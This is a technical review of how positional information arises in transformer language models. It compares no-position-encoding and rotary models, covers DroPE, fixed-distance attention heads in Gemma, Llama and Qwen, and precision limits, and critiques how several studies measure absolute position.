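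Kazemnejad and colleagues trained 12-layer models of about 107 million parameters and compared the attention patterns of NoPE models with those of models that had explicit encodings. NoPE's patterns were most similar to those of models with T5's relative bias, which adds a learned number to each attention score according to the distance between tokens. They were least similar to those of models with sinusoidal vectors or RoPE. Kazemnejad and colleagues take this as a sign that NoPE learns relative position in practice. But their measure records only the most similar pair of heads in each layer. Two models with one evenly attending head in each layer would score as similar even if all their other heads differed, so the measure doesn't identify how NoPE obtains position.

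A more direct test would be to insert a second BOS token early in the text, which should double the average of the marked token. If the model derives position from that average, token 200 should then behave like token 100. If it uses variance, multiplying the early heads' outputs by $\sqrt 2$ should have a similar effect. An experimenter would have to check that the second BOS token doesn't also make the model treat the text as a new document.

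### Texts made of identical tokens

All three mechanisms fail if every token is the same. Suppose all tokens have the value $v$. A head's output at position $i$ is then

$$o_i = \sum_{n \le i} \alpha_{i,n}\, v = v \sum_{n \le i} \alpha_{i,n} = v,$$

because the weights sum to 1. Every position receives the same vector, whether it averages 3 copies or 3,000. The feedforward part cannot introduce a difference, so the same holds in every later layer. The variance doesn't shrink, and every pair of positions has a similarity of 1.

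*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) uses this result as the first step in a longer argument about training. The paper also proves that a NoPE model attends exactly evenly on such a text, since all its scores are equal. With RoPE, the scores can still depend on distance, so the weights may be uneven. But the derivation above doesn't assume even weights, and RoPE leaves the values unrotated, so a rotary model also produces the same vector at every position.

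One distinct token at the start is enough to change this. If the BOS token has the value $b$ and all later tokens have the value $v$, an evenly attending head outputs

$$o_i = \frac{1}{i}\,b + \left(1 - \frac{1}{i}\right)v .$$

The outputs now lie at different points on the line between $b$ and $v$, and move closer to $v$ as the text gets longer. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that instructions at the start of a prompt can serve the same purpose.

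Researchers can study position in GPT-2 by repeating a single token, because the input vectors still differ from position to position. In a NoPE or rotary model, this method reveals nothing unless the first token is distinct, and even then it mainly reveals the signal created by that token. Ordinary text has varied content, which could supply other positional signals.

### Why positional attention develops slowly

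The same cancellation makes it hard for a NoPE model to learn positional heads. If training raises the score of token $n$ slightly, the head's output changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial a_{i,n}} = \alpha_{i,n}\,(v_n - o_i).$$

If all values are equal, $v_n - o_i$ is zero. Moving attention from one token to another then has no effect on the output, so the gradient with respect to the query and key matrices is zero.

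Gelberg and colleagues extend this argument to texts whose tokens start out nearly identical. They measure how positional a head is with

$$A^c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{n\le i} c_{i,n}\,\alpha_{i,n}, \qquad \sum_{n \le i} c_{i,n} = 0 ,$$

where $T$ is the length of the text and the numbers $c_{i,n}$ describe the pattern of interest. For a previous-token head, $c_{i,n}$ can be 1 for the previous token and $-1/(i-1)$ for each of the others. Even attention then scores 0 and a perfect previous-token head scores close to 1. Their theorem states that if the initial embeddings are close together, a NoPE model's $A^c$ and its gradients stay small in every layer. Attention only averages the vectors, so it cannot spread them out.

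The premise that embeddings start out nearly equal fits some networks better than others. Embeddings start with small entries, so they are close together in absolute terms. But many models normalise the residual stream before each attention layer, which in Chi and colleagues' analysis makes random embeddings nearly perpendicular. Gelberg and colleagues' direct measurements are more convincing. At the start of training, they found much smaller gradients toward current-token and previous-token patterns in NoPE models than in rotary ones, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

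A NoPE model also has to learn positional attention in stages. A single NoPE head cannot attend to a fixed distance, as the next section explains, so one layer has to produce a position signal before a later layer can use it. With RoPE, offsets affect the attention scores from the first training step.

Gelberg and colleagues compared half-billion-parameter models trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, and NoPE had a higher loss than RoPE throughout. Kazemnejad and colleagues, however, saw no significant gap between NoPE, RoPE and ALiBi in 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on computer code. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) reports that a 1.1-billion-parameter NoPE model performed similarly to a rotary model on texts up to the training length of 2,048 tokens. The studies used different data and training budgets, so they don't establish how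 the gap changes with model size.

### Removing RoPE after pretraining

If NoPE's main weakness is slow learning, a model could train with RoPE first and drop it later. Gelberg and colleagues published this method, which they call DroPE, in December 2025. They trained a model with RoPE on 14 billion tokens, removed the rotation from every layer, and trained it on another 2 billion tokens at the same sequence length. Its final perplexity was about the same as that of a model that kept RoPE for all 16 billion tokens, and lower than that of a model trained without RoPE from the start.

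They then tested retrieval from texts twice as long as those in training. Each text contained hidden facts labelled with keys, and the model had to find the facts for several keys, the fact for one key, or every fact stored under one key. These are the success rates in percent over 500 trials:

| Model | Several keys | One key | Every fact for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
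| RoPE with rescaled frequencies (NTK method) | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| NoPE from the start | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

DroPE outperforms NoPE by a large margin only on the first task. Both avoid the problem unmodified rotary models have with longer texts, where the slow rotations reach angles that did not occur in training.

The method also works on existing models. SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model pretrained on 600 billion tokens, recovered over 95% of its benchmark performance after fewer than 5 billion tokens of further training without RoPE. After 20 billion tokens of the same training, Llama 2 7B averaged 26.1 on three long-text tasks, compared with 20.0 for the original and 21.9 for the better of two versions with rescaled frequencies.

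These results support the idea that the causal mask can supply enough position information for a capable language model, and that learning to use it from scratch is the harder part. They don't show what replaces the rotary signal. The recalibrated model might rebuild its previous-token heads from running averages, or rely more on content. Comparing one model's heads before and after the change would help distinguish these possibilities.

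### Longer texts and unfamiliar distances

NoPE's reputation for handling longer texts comes largely from experiments by Kazemnejad and colleagues. They trained models on ten tasks, such as copying, sorting and addition. For most tasks, the training problems had lengths up to 20 and the test problems had lengths up to 40. NoPE ranked best overall, slightly ahead of T5's relative bias and well ahead of sinusoidal vectors and RoPE.

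*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* reports the opposite order for NoPE and added position vectors from the one in Kazemnejad's experiments, probably because the training setups differed. Kazemnejad's models were tested at later positions whose vectors had never appeared in training, while in the other study every position vector appeared in training.

NoPE models don't extend to arbitrary lengths either. The perplexity of Kazemnejad's code model, trained on 1,024-token sequences, didn't rise until texts reached about 1,800 tokens, while the rotary version failed soon after 1,024. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* likewise found that NoPE reduced the problem without solving it. The fading of the $1/i$ and variance signals may contribute to these failures, but neither study tested this.

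Nevermann and Gros (September 2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, separated the effect of distance from that of text length. Their models always received 256 tokens and had to copy a string of ten random tokens after a delay. The delay was between 15 and 25 tokens in training and ranged up to 120 in testing. Models with NoPE, ALiBi and RoPE all did well at the trained delays. Outside that range, NoPE did best and RoPE worst, although the fixed text length meant that RoPE used no new rotation angles.

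This result need not mean that NoPE measures distance better. Special tokens mark both the end of the original string and the place where copying starts, so a model can find the string partly by content. Once it has copied one token, an induction head can continue the string regardless of the delay. A rotary model can instead learn to look 15 to 25 places back, which works in training but fails at other delays. Nevermann and Gros did not examine the attention heads, so this explanation is untested.

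Other experiments show some drawbacks of NoPE. When a second copying task used delays of 45 to 55 tokens, NoPE and ALiBi models became worse at the first task within its trained range, whereas RoPE models did not. The main results come from models with eight layers and 512 coordinates and use the best of five training runs, though the runs differed little. In much narrower models, NoPE struggled to learn the copying task even at the trained delays, while ALiBi and RoPE were far more reliable.

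## How rotary models attend to a fixed distance

Unlike a NoPE model, a rotary model doesn't need an earlier layer to build a position signal, so even a first-layer head can attend to the previous token. Gemma 7B has such a head. Barbero and colleagues found that it relies mostly on the fastest rotations, and they describe a simple construction that would produce its attention pattern.

### Turning the query back by one step

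Suppose every token has the same key $k$ before rotation, and every query is that key turned back by one position, $q = R(-1)\,k$. The score of the token $r$ places back is then

$$q^\top R(-r)\,k = k^\top R(1-r)\,k = \sum_i P_i \cos\big((r-1)\,\theta_i\big),$$

where $P_i$ is the squared length of the key's $i$-th pair of coordinates. At $r = 1$ every cosine equals 1. At any other whole-number distance every cosine is below 1, because no whole multiple of a standard rotary frequency is exactly a whole number of turns. The score therefore has a single highest point, at the previous token, whatever the words are.

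Rotating the query back by $K$ positions moves the highest attention score to distance $K$. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any nonzero query and any distance, there is a key for which the score is highest at that distance.

One frequency is enough in principle but works badly, because some distances come very close to a whole number of turns. Gemma's fastest frequency is 1 radian per token. The token at distance 45 is 44 steps from the target, and 44 radians is almost exactly seven turns, so its cosine is 0.9998. Gemma's second frequency is $10000^{-2/256} \approx 0.931$. Over the same 44 steps it turns by 40.9 radians, about six and a half turns, and its cosine is $-0.99$. With $P = 1$ for both frequencies, the scores are:

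| Distance | Frequency 1 | Frequency 0.931 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 1.73 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.73 |
| 45 | 0.9998 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| 89 | 0.999 | 0.98 | 1.98 |

The second frequency cancels the false peak at distance 45, but the two frequencies nearly line up again at distance 89. Adding more frequencies removes that peak too. With Gemma's eight fastest frequencies at equal strength, the target distance scores the maximum of 8, each of its two neighbours scores 5.6, and distance 89 scores 1.4.

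Slow frequencies contribute almost nothing to this selection. Gemma's slowest frequency rotates by about 0.0001 radians per token, so its cosine is only about $6 \times 10^{-9}$ higher at the target than at the neighbouring tokens.

The softmax turns these gaps into attention weights. Barbero and colleagues prove that a rotary head can give the previous token a weight as close to 1 as desired, provided the text has a fixed maximum length and the queries and keys can grow as long as necessary. How long depends on the gap. To give the target 100 times the weight of the token at distance 45, a head with only the first frequency needs

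$$P = \frac{\ln 100}{1 - \cos 44} \approx 29{,}000 .$$

With both frequencies, a strength of 2.3 each is enough. (Both figures leave out the factor $1/\sqrt{d_h}$.)

### High frequencies in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues investigated which frequencies Gemma uses by measuring the length of each coordinate pair in the queries and keys, averaged over ten Shakespeare quotations. The product of a pair's query and key lengths is the most that the pair can add to the score. In every layer, the lowest-frequency pairs are the longest on average, and Barbero and colleagues suspect that these carry content. The high frequencies are prominent mainly in the first and last layers.

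In the first layer, two of the 16 heads use high frequencies unusually heavily. Head 8 attends to the previous token and head 5 to the current one. A head in the last layer also attends to the current token and relies on high frequencies. The purpose of a current-token head is unclear, since the residual stream already carries each token's information forward, and Barbero and colleagues suggest it could be an accident of training. They found another such head in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, again with unusually strong high frequencies. The value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, show no similar pattern in either model.

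These lengths give only an upper limit on the score, because a long query pair and a long key pair contribute nothing if they are perpendicular. Barbero and colleagues therefore compared the actual scores with the highest scores possible for vectors of those lengths. Over the first seven tokens after BOS, head 8 scored the previous token between 13.7 and 35.3 and the current token between −1.5 and 5.2. The smallest gap at any position was 10.6, so the previous token received at least about 40,000 times as much attention weight as the current one.

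The scores for the previous token were 18% to 45% of the possible maximum, while the two current-token heads in Gemma reached roughly 70% to 90%. Barbero and colleagues expect this difference, because a current-token head only has to make queries and keys equal, whereas a previous-token head has to learn a different rotation for each pair. Still, a head at 18% of the maximum could be doing a good deal besides the construction. A more informative test would measure the angle between query and key in each pair and compare it with that pair's frequency.

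### Why a single NoPE head cannot do this

Without rotation, the score is $q_m^\top k_n$. In the first layer, both vectors depend only on the two tokens, so two copies of the same word always receive the same score. Barbero and colleagues use the text "BOS, x, x". From the third position, the two copies of x have the same score $s$ and BOS has some score $b$. The weight of each copy is

$$\frac{e^s}{e^b + 2e^s} = \frac{1}{2 + e^{\,b-s}} < \frac12 .$$

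The head therefore can't put nearly all its attention on either the previous token or the current one, however large the norms of its queries and keys are.

A NoPE head can't reliably single out the previous token, even in texts with no repeated words. The last token of "dog bites man" attends to the same vectors as the last token of "bites dog man", so a single head can't favour "bites" in the first text and "dog" in the second. The head can single out the current token by matching its identity, unless the same word appears elsewhere in the text.

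Both arguments assume that the stream vectors contain no position information. This is true in the first layer of a NoPE model but usually not in later layers. Barbero and colleagues say that their result applies to one head in isolation and not to a stack of layers.

### Does RoPE make attention fade with distance?

Su and colleagues listed decay with distance as one of RoPE's advantages. Later work cited this decay as the reason for raising the base to 500,000, which would slow it. Barbero and colleagues argue that decay is unlikely to be the main reason RoPE is useful.

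The score decays with distance when the query and key point the same way before rotation, and even then it falls gradually. If Gemma's frequencies all contribute equally, the score is about 0.7 of its value at distance 0 by distance 10 and a little under half by distance 100, because half of the frequencies are below 0.01 radians per token.

A query and key that start out misaligned can come into alignment as the distance between them grows. In the construction above, the score rises from distance 0 to distance 1, and if the query is turned back by 50 positions, the score is highest at distance 50. Barbero and colleagues also repeated one random query and one random key at every position, and the scores showed no clear decay with distance.

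The result for random vectors is weaker evidence than it may seem, because their expected score is already zero at distance zero and so cannot decay. Gemma's previous-token head is better evidence that scores need not decay with distance, because it is a trained head whose score is higher one place back than at the current token.

RoPE does not force a model to attend less to distant tokens, but a trained rotary model may still do so on average, for instance because nearby words are more useful for predicting the next one. ALiBi's penalty, by contrast, always lowers the attention score as distance grows.

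### Fixed-distance heads in three models

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, searched Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct for fixed-distance heads, which produce a diagonal line, or slash, on a plot of attention weights. They cut 500 long texts to 6,000 tokens each and averaged the weight that each head gives to the token a set number of places back. They counted a head if this average was at least 0.1.

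All three models have heads that pass this test at distances below 5. The threshold is fairly loose, since a head that just passes sends 90% of its attention elsewhere. But it is far above chance, since a head that attended evenly would give the current token an average of about 0.0015 of its attention in texts of this length.

The heads don't depend on meaningful text. On sequences of random tokens, their average weight at the preferred distance was generally at least as high as on real text, and most heads kept at least half of it. Cheng and colleagues also describe heads with a preferred distance above 500 or even 1,000, but the preference is slight. These heads give that distance an average weight of only about 0.001, while attention spread evenly would give a token 1,000 places back an average of about 0.0004.

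#### Why the queries and keys barely vary

The construction requires queries and keys that are nearly the same for every token. To test this, Cheng and colleagues collected a head's queries for all tokens, before rotation, and measured the share of their total squared length lying along a single direction. They did the same for the keys. In each model, the average share for the fixed-distance heads exceeded 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both, and it was lower for other heads. The vectors' lengths also varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 12% of the mean.

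The residual stream varies far more from token to token, and the query and key matrices don't have low rank either. The uniformity must therefore come from how the matrices act on the stream. Cheng and colleagues found two ways this happens in the first layer.

In Gemma, and less strictly in Llama, the token embeddings lie close to a cone, so they all have a similar component along one axis. Write an embedding as $x = c\,v + u$, where $v$ is the axis, $c$ is nearly the same for all tokens, and $u$ differs between them. The key is

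$$W_K x = c\,W_K v + W_K u .$$

If $W_K$ stretches $v$ much more than it stretches $u$, the first term dominates and all keys are nearly equal.

Qwen2.5 adds a learned constant vector, called a bias, to every query and key. Cheng and colleagues conclude that this bias outweighs the part that depends on the token. One sentence of the paper reverses the sizes, but this is probably a slip, because a small bias could not have this effect. They don't trace how the uniformity arises in later layers, where the stream also contains the output of earlier heads.

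#### Which frequencies matter

If both queries and keys are constant, the score at distance $r$ is

$$\sum_i A_i \cos(\theta_i r + \varphi_i),$$

with strengths $A_i$ and phases $\varphi_i$ that don't depend on the tokens. The construction for distance $K$ is the case $\varphi_i = -K\theta_i$, where all cosines peak together. If only the keys are constant, the strengths and phases depend on the current token, and so may the distance that the head prefers.

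Cheng and colleagues divided the frequencies into fast, middle and slow groups, then left some pairs in one group unrotated. In Qwen2.5, which has 64 frequencies per head, they switched off rotation for six at a time. Leaving fast pairs unrotated reduced attention to the preferred distance in all three models. The middle group had a milder effect and the slow group the smallest. The experiment agrees with Barbero's results for Gemma, and it is stronger evidence than the lengths of the pairs because it changes the rotation and measures the effect on attention.

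Cheng and colleagues also proved that training can produce such a head. In a simplified two-layer model, gradient descent produces a previous-token head in the first layer if the embeddings lie on a cone and the faster frequencies add up to a sharp peak at distance zero. Other conditions could also lead to fixed-distance heads.

### A signature in the weights

If previous-token heads use rotation in this way, it should be visible in their weights without running the model on any text. For one pair of coordinates, the score at distance $r$ has the form

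$$A\cos(r\theta) + B\sin(r\theta).$$

The cosine term is the same for a token $r$ places back and one $r$ places ahead, so only the sine term distinguishes the two directions. In the previous-token construction, $A$ is proportional to $\cos\theta$ and $B$ to $\sin\theta$. The sine term therefore accounts for 71% of the squared strength, $A^2 + B^2$, at a frequency of 1 radian per token, but only 1% at 0.1 radians per token.

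Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, computed the share of each head's rotary weights that goes into the sine terms, and compared it with how strongly the head attends to the previous token:

| Model | Position signal | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | RoPE on a quarter of each head | 0.53 |
| Pythia 1.4B | RoPE on a quarter of each head | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | RoPE | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 small | learned vectors | −0.14 |
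| OPT 1.3B | learned vectors | −0.06 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | learned vectors | −0.09 |

Li paired the coordinates in the three models with learned vectors as if they used RoPE, and found no statistically significant correlations. The signature is therefore specific to rotary models. It only moderately predicts what a head does, since a correlation of 0.5 accounts for about a quarter of the variation between heads.

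#### Removing the sine terms

Li also removed the sine terms from one head at a time and measured the loss on repeated random strings, which induction heads normally predict well. In the two Pythia models, the loss rose most when the sine terms were removed from the head that attends most strongly to the previous token. In Llama 3 8B, it rose most for the head that does so second most strongly.

| Model | Head | Loss before | Loss after |
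|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | L5H2 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia 1.4B | L1H11 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | L14H26 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

Removing the sine term does damage because it can move the score's peak. In the one-frequency example, the full score is $\cos(r-1)$, which peaks at the previous token. Without the sine term, it becomes $0.54\cos r$, which peaks at the current token. In Pythia's L5H2, Li observed that the peak at the previous token flattened. Altering the model's other strong previous-token heads had almost no effect, perhaps because several heads do the same job.

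Although a trained rotary model can depend on the sine terms, not every rotary model needs them. Li trained small two-layer models with a penalty that pushed the sine terms to zero. The models took about 1.4 times as many steps to learn induction, but their previous-token heads still peaked at the right distance. A score made only of cosines is the same at equal distances before and after the current token, so a peak at the previous token comes with an equal peak at the next token. The causal mask hides the next token, so the second peak has no effect.

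The signature also can't be used to predict which head will become a previous-token head. Li examined 22 training checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters. In both models, the strength of previous-token attention in the relevant head rose from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000. The signature appeared over the same interval, and the head's weights did not stand out before then.

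### One copying task with different encodings

*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, the July 2026 paper whose one-head task appears in the first section, also compares transformers that differ only in position encoding, whereas trained language models also differ in data, size and design. Each transformer has two layers and four heads and is trained on texts of at most 16 tokens to output, at every position, the token from three places back. At length 48, the rotary model still copies perfectly, while the model with learned position vectors gets 37% of tokens right.

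The second model remains accurate at the positions that occurred in training and drops to chance at later positions. A third of the positions in a 48-token text are within the trained range, which accounts for most of the 37%. The rotary model's copying head has the same attention profile at lengths 16 and 48, with its peak three places back.

The one-layer, one-head version has no feedforward part, so its queries and keys are easier to inspect. After training with RoPE, the keys share a common direction, and so do the queries. For a distance of 3, this common part accounts for 80% of the keys' squared length and 86% of the queries'. The cosine similarity between the average query and the average key is −0.40, but it rises to 0.87 when the key is rotated back by three positions. The learned solution here closely resembles the construction. The same direct comparison of angles would be useful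 for Gemma.

For a distance of 1, the match is poorer. The average query is more similar to the unturned key (0.71) than to the key turned back by one position (0.62), so the shared parts alone would make the head attend to the current token. The head avoids this by lowering the current token's score based on its content, much as GPT-2's early heads do. A previous-token head in a rotary model therefore need not follow the construction exactly. Gemma's head 8 might also use some content-based suppression, which would help explain why its scores are well below the maximum. As in GPT-2, a text with adjacent repeated words would test this.

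#### Other relative encodings

The same one-head experiment covers two other relative encodings. ALiBi reaches about 97% accuracy for a distance of 1, but only 11% to 13% for a distance of 2, compared with 5% for guessing. T5's relative bias learns both distances but loses accuracy faster than RoPE as the text gets longer, because it gives all distant tokens the same bias and their combined attention weight increases.

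Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, explain ALiBi's failure by considering a single head whose scores depend only on position. With ALiBi, the score is a straight-line function of the key's position, so its maximum must be at the first token or the current one, not at a token in between. ALiBi's success at distance 1 must therefore involve content, for instance to suppress the current token.

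Han and colleagues also show when a head's rule carries over to longer texts. A rotary head that attends $K$ places back keeps doing so unless one of the new, larger distances scores higher. But a head with one preferred distance cannot copy the first half of a text into the second half as texts vary in length, because the right distance is always half the length of the text. An induction head can still copy the text by matching content, a mechanism the theory leaves out.

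#### Attention spreads out in longer texts

Even if the peak stays in place, its weight falls as the text grows, because every added token takes some share of the attention. If the target's score exceeds every other score by at least $\mu$ in a text of $L$ tokens, its weight is at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + (L-1)\,e^{-\mu}} .$$

In the one-head rotary model for distance 3, the measured weight at length $L$ follows $1/(1 + 0.0096\,(L-1))$ fairly closely, which gives 0.87 at length 16 and 0.69 at length 48. If the trend continued, the weight would be about 0.09 at length 1,000, so perfect copying at length 48 doesn't imply success at every length.

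Gemma's much larger gaps let it keep most of its attention on the previous token in longer texts. The smallest gap that Barbero and colleagues measured between the scores of the previous and current tokens was 10.6. If every other token scored 10.6 below the previous one, the previous token would still have a weight of about 0.83 in a text of 8,000 tokens.

### Limits from finite precision

In exact arithmetic, a rotary score has one highest point however long the text is, but rounding can turn near-ties into exact ties. For a head that targets distance 1 with a single frequency of 1 radian per token, the cosines at distances 1 and 45 are 1 and 0.9998. Both round to 1 in bfloat16, so the two distances get the same score. In 32-bit precision, the same happens at distance 711, because 710 radians is within 0.0001 radians of 113 full turns.

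Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, use this to define the length up to which a fixed-distance head is reliable. They require the target's weight to be exactly 1 after rounding, so its lead over every other token must be so large that the softmax rounds their weights to zero. For a head with one frequency $\theta$ and strength $C$, a sufficient condition up to length $L$ is

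$$C\Big(1 - \max_{1 \le n \le L}\cos(n\theta)\Big) \ge f ,$$

where $f$ is the smallest number for which $e^{-f}$ rounds to zero. In 32-bit precision, $f$ is about 104. For $\theta = 1$, the required strength is about 12,000 at length 43, where the closest rival is 25 steps from the target. At length 44 it jumps to about 660,000, because the near-tie at 44 steps comes into range.

The criterion is stricter than a language model needs, since a previous-token head can be useful with an attention weight of 0.9. Real heads also combine many frequencies, which keeps the scores of most other positions much further below the target's. The criterion shows that a given head is guaranteed to work over some range, which depends on the number format, but it doesn't give that range for Gemma or Llama.

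Jerad and colleagues also trained small classifiers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. One task was to decide whether a string ends with a particular symbol, which the model can do by attending one place back from an end marker. They recorded the maximum length up to which each model made no mistakes and averaged it over training runs. RoPE did better than NoPE with six of the seven bases tested. The exception was the standard base of 10,000, which averaged only 45.5 symbols.

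When the task was to decide whether a string *starts* with the symbol, NoPE averaged 470.5 symbols and RoPE between 146.9 and 402.9, depending on the base. The model has to find the first symbol from any distance, so a preference for particular distances can interfere. Jerad and colleagues did not examine the attention heads, so it is unclear whether rounding, the spreading of attention or something else caused the rotary models' errors on longer strings.

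## How rotary models tell absolute position

RoPE provides the offset between two tokens, which is all a head needs to attend three places back. Rotary models also treat a pair of tokens differently at position 5 and at position 100, even if the distance between them is the same. The rotation depends only on that distance, so it cannot account for the difference. The model has to get absolute position from a landmark, such as the start of the text, by using the distance to the landmark as the position. Language models also measure position from landmarks within a text, such as the last line break.

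### How attention stops being purely relative

In the first layer, queries and keys depend on the tokens alone, so the same two words at the same distance have the same score anywhere in a text. Their attention weight can still differ, because the softmax divides by a sum over all visible tokens. If the score is some function $f$ of distance and positions start at 0, the weight that position $m$ gives to position $n$ is

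$$\alpha_{m,n} = \frac{e^{f(m-n)}}{Z_m}, \qquad Z_m = \sum_{d=0}^{m} e^{f(d)} .$$

The numerator depends only on distance, but the denominator $Z_m$ gains a term with every position. If all scores are equal, the token three places back receives a weight of 1/6 from position 5 and 1/101 from position 100. The effect is much weaker in a head that focuses on nearby tokens. If the score falls by 1 with each token of distance, $Z_5$ and $Z_{100}$ differ by only about 0.25%.

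From the second layer on, queries and keys can contain position information too, for example from the running averages that can carry position in NoPE models. The similarity of two such averages depends on their absolute positions. It is about 0.71 between positions 5 and 10 but 0.97 between positions 95 and 100, even though both pairs are five positions apart. If a later head's queries and keys include such averages, its scores depend on absolute position even after RoPE rotates them.

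Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind RoPE*, prove that the causal mask can make attention scores depend on position even in a network without learned parameters, and that these scores tend to favour nearby pairs of tokens. They find the same pattern in trained models, where the learned weights amplify it. In modern language models with RoPE, they consistently find that the mask distorts score patterns that would otherwise depend only on distance.

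### A measure of absolute position

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured how far attention in Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models departs from a pure function of distance. They used 64 passages from Wikipedia, each 256 tokens long. For every head they sampled 4,000 pairs of query position $m$ and key position $n$ and fitted two regressions:

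$$a_{m,n} = f(m-n) + \varepsilon, \qquad a_{m,n} = f(m-n) + \beta m + \gamma n + \varepsilon .$$

The left-hand regression has a free parameter for every distance, so it can fit any purely relative pattern, including the sum of cosines that RoPE produces. The measure, $\Delta R^2$, is the additional share of variance the right-hand regression explains.

The added terms can capture only a straight-line trend. The query position $m$ equals $n$ plus the distance, and $f$ already covers every function of distance, so $m$ and $n$ together add only one degree of freedom. A head whose scores rose and fell several times along the text could have a $\Delta R^2$ near zero.

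Averaged over heads, $\Delta R^2$ is 0.014 in Llama 3.2 3B, 0.015 in Qwen2.5 3B and 0.018 in Mistral 7B. Absolute position therefore explains only 1% to 2% of the variance on average, though $\Delta R^2$ in the strongest heads reaches 0.05 in Llama 3.2 1B, 0.11 in Qwen and 0.24 in Mistral. Llama's average is nearly the same on random tokens as on Wikipedia text, so the effect doesn't come from how articles tend to begin.

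The effect is strongest in the first 25 tokens. In Llama 3.2 3B, $\Delta R^2$ is 0.296 for queries at positions 0 to 4, 0.080 at 5 to 11, 0.032 at 12 to 24, and 0.003 from 200 on. Ruscio and colleagues attribute this to the softmax denominator, which changes fastest at the start.

Another possible explanation is the BOS token, which Llama places at position 0 of every text and which many heads attend to heavily. Queries at positions 0 to 4 form 15 pairs with visible tokens, and 5 of those pairs involve position 0. For queries from position 200 on, only about 1 pair in 230 does. A head that recognised BOS but had no information about any other position could therefore have a high $\Delta R^2$ for early queries and a low one for late queries. Leaving position 0 out of the regression would help distinguish the two explanations.

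### Removing the causal mask

Ruscio and colleagues propose that absolute position comes from two sources, the softmax denominator under the causal mask and content in the residual stream that varies with position. To separate them, they removed the mask, so that every token attended to the whole text and every denominator had 256 terms. They attribute the $\Delta R^2$ that remained to the residual stream and the part that disappeared to the mask.

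| Model | $\Delta R^2$ with mask | Without mask | Share remaining | Mean share remaining per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0121 | 0.0022 | 18% | not reported |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0143 | 0.0051 | 35% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0135 | 0.0048 | 36% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.0153 | 0.0014 | 9% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0182 | 0.0022 | 12% | 66% |

The last two columns conflict. A whole model's share is a weighted average of its layers' shares, so it must lie between the lowest and highest of them. In Llama 3.2 3B, every layer keeps between 50% and 70%, but the whole model keeps 35%. Qwen's layers keep between 15% and 30%, but the whole model keeps 9%. For Mistral, the two columns disagree on whether the residual stream is the major or minor source.

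This makes it hard to trust the paper's explanation of the differences between models. Ruscio and colleagues argue that Qwen's rescaled rotary frequencies suppress the residual-stream part, and that Mistral's sliding window, which limits how far back a token can attend, lets that part accumulate with depth. But the three models differ in many other ways, and the original Mistral 7B's window covers 4,096 tokens, so it would exclude nothing in a 256-token text.

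Ruscio and colleagues removed the mask from models trained with one and did not retrain them. Removing the mask changes the residual stream as well as the denominators, so the part that remains may differ from what it was before. The split also assumes that the two parts add. As an indirect check, they compared two ways of disabling RoPE with the mask in place, switching off the rotations and scrambling the frequencies. Both raised $\Delta R^2$ by similar factors in Llama (2.88 and 2.71) and Mistral (2.14 and 2.12), but the factors differed more in Qwen (3.24 and 2.42). Even perfect agreement would be weak support, because neither change alters the mask.

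### Scores or weights

Ruscio and colleagues define $\Delta R^2$ on attention scores. A head computes its scores before applying the softmax, so the softmax denominator cannot alter the scores in that layer. In the first layer, the scores depend only on the token embeddings and the rotation, so removing the mask should leave them unchanged and preserve 100% of $\Delta R^2$. But the reported share that remains in the first layer is about 50% for Mistral, between 50% and 70% for Llama 3.2 3B, and between 15% and 30% for Qwen. Unless these values are wrong, they must have been computed from attention weights rather than scores, at least in the layer-by-layer analysis.

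If the measure uses attention weights, much of the mask's contribution arises simply because these weights are larger on average when fewer tokens are visible. This happens in any causal model, even an untrained one, and does not show that later layers use the difference.

If the measure uses attention scores, the mask can contribute only through earlier layers, where it changes the attention weights and so produces a signal in the residual stream. The two proposed sources would then be successive stages of one process, and removing the mask could not separate them.

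Using weights raises another problem, because removing the mask holds the number of terms in the denominator constant but not their sum. If a head scores the current and earlier tokens at 0 and later tokens far below that, its denominator at position $m$ is about $m+1$ with or without the mask. A rotary head can approximate this over a limited range, because rotation distinguishes earlier tokens from later ones. Part of what Ruscio and colleagues attribute to the residual stream could therefore come from the edge of the text.

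Kim and colleagues' finding is about the scores themselves, so it does not depend on this question. The evidence that rotary attention carries absolute position is therefore stronger than the evidence for Ruscio's division of it between two sources.

### The first token as a landmark

Under the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so its vector at every layer depends only on its own embedding. If BOS always comes first, that vector is identical in every text. Ruscio and colleagues confirmed this for Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral on eight texts, though it follows from the architecture. The vector's length, however, depends on training. In Llama 3.2 3B, the vector's length grows from 1.1 at the input to about 594 in the middle layers, roughly 14 times the typical length at other positions.

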